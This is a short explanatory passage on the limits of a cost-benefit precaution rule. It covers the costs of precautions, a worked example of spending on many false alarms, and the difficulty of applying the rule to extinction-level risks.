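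The rule treats the precaution itself as safe. But the National Academies note that caution may fail to protect people if it uses up resources they need elsewhere or creates significant new risks. Those harms belong in C, as Sunstein would insist.

The cost of responding to false alarms also adds up. If a government faces 100 separate alarms, each with a 1% chance of being real, and spends $1 million on each, it will pay $100 million to prevent, on average, one disaster. That is well worth it if the disaster would cost billions, but not if it would cost $20 million.

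The rule is least helpful for catastrophes such as human extinction, where L is so large that even a tiny p seems to justify almost any expense. The precaution might also have a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance by delaying a technology that would have protected people from another danger. People would need evidence about whether the precaution is more likely to prevent a catastrophe or cause one, and there may be very little evidence about dangers that have never happened.
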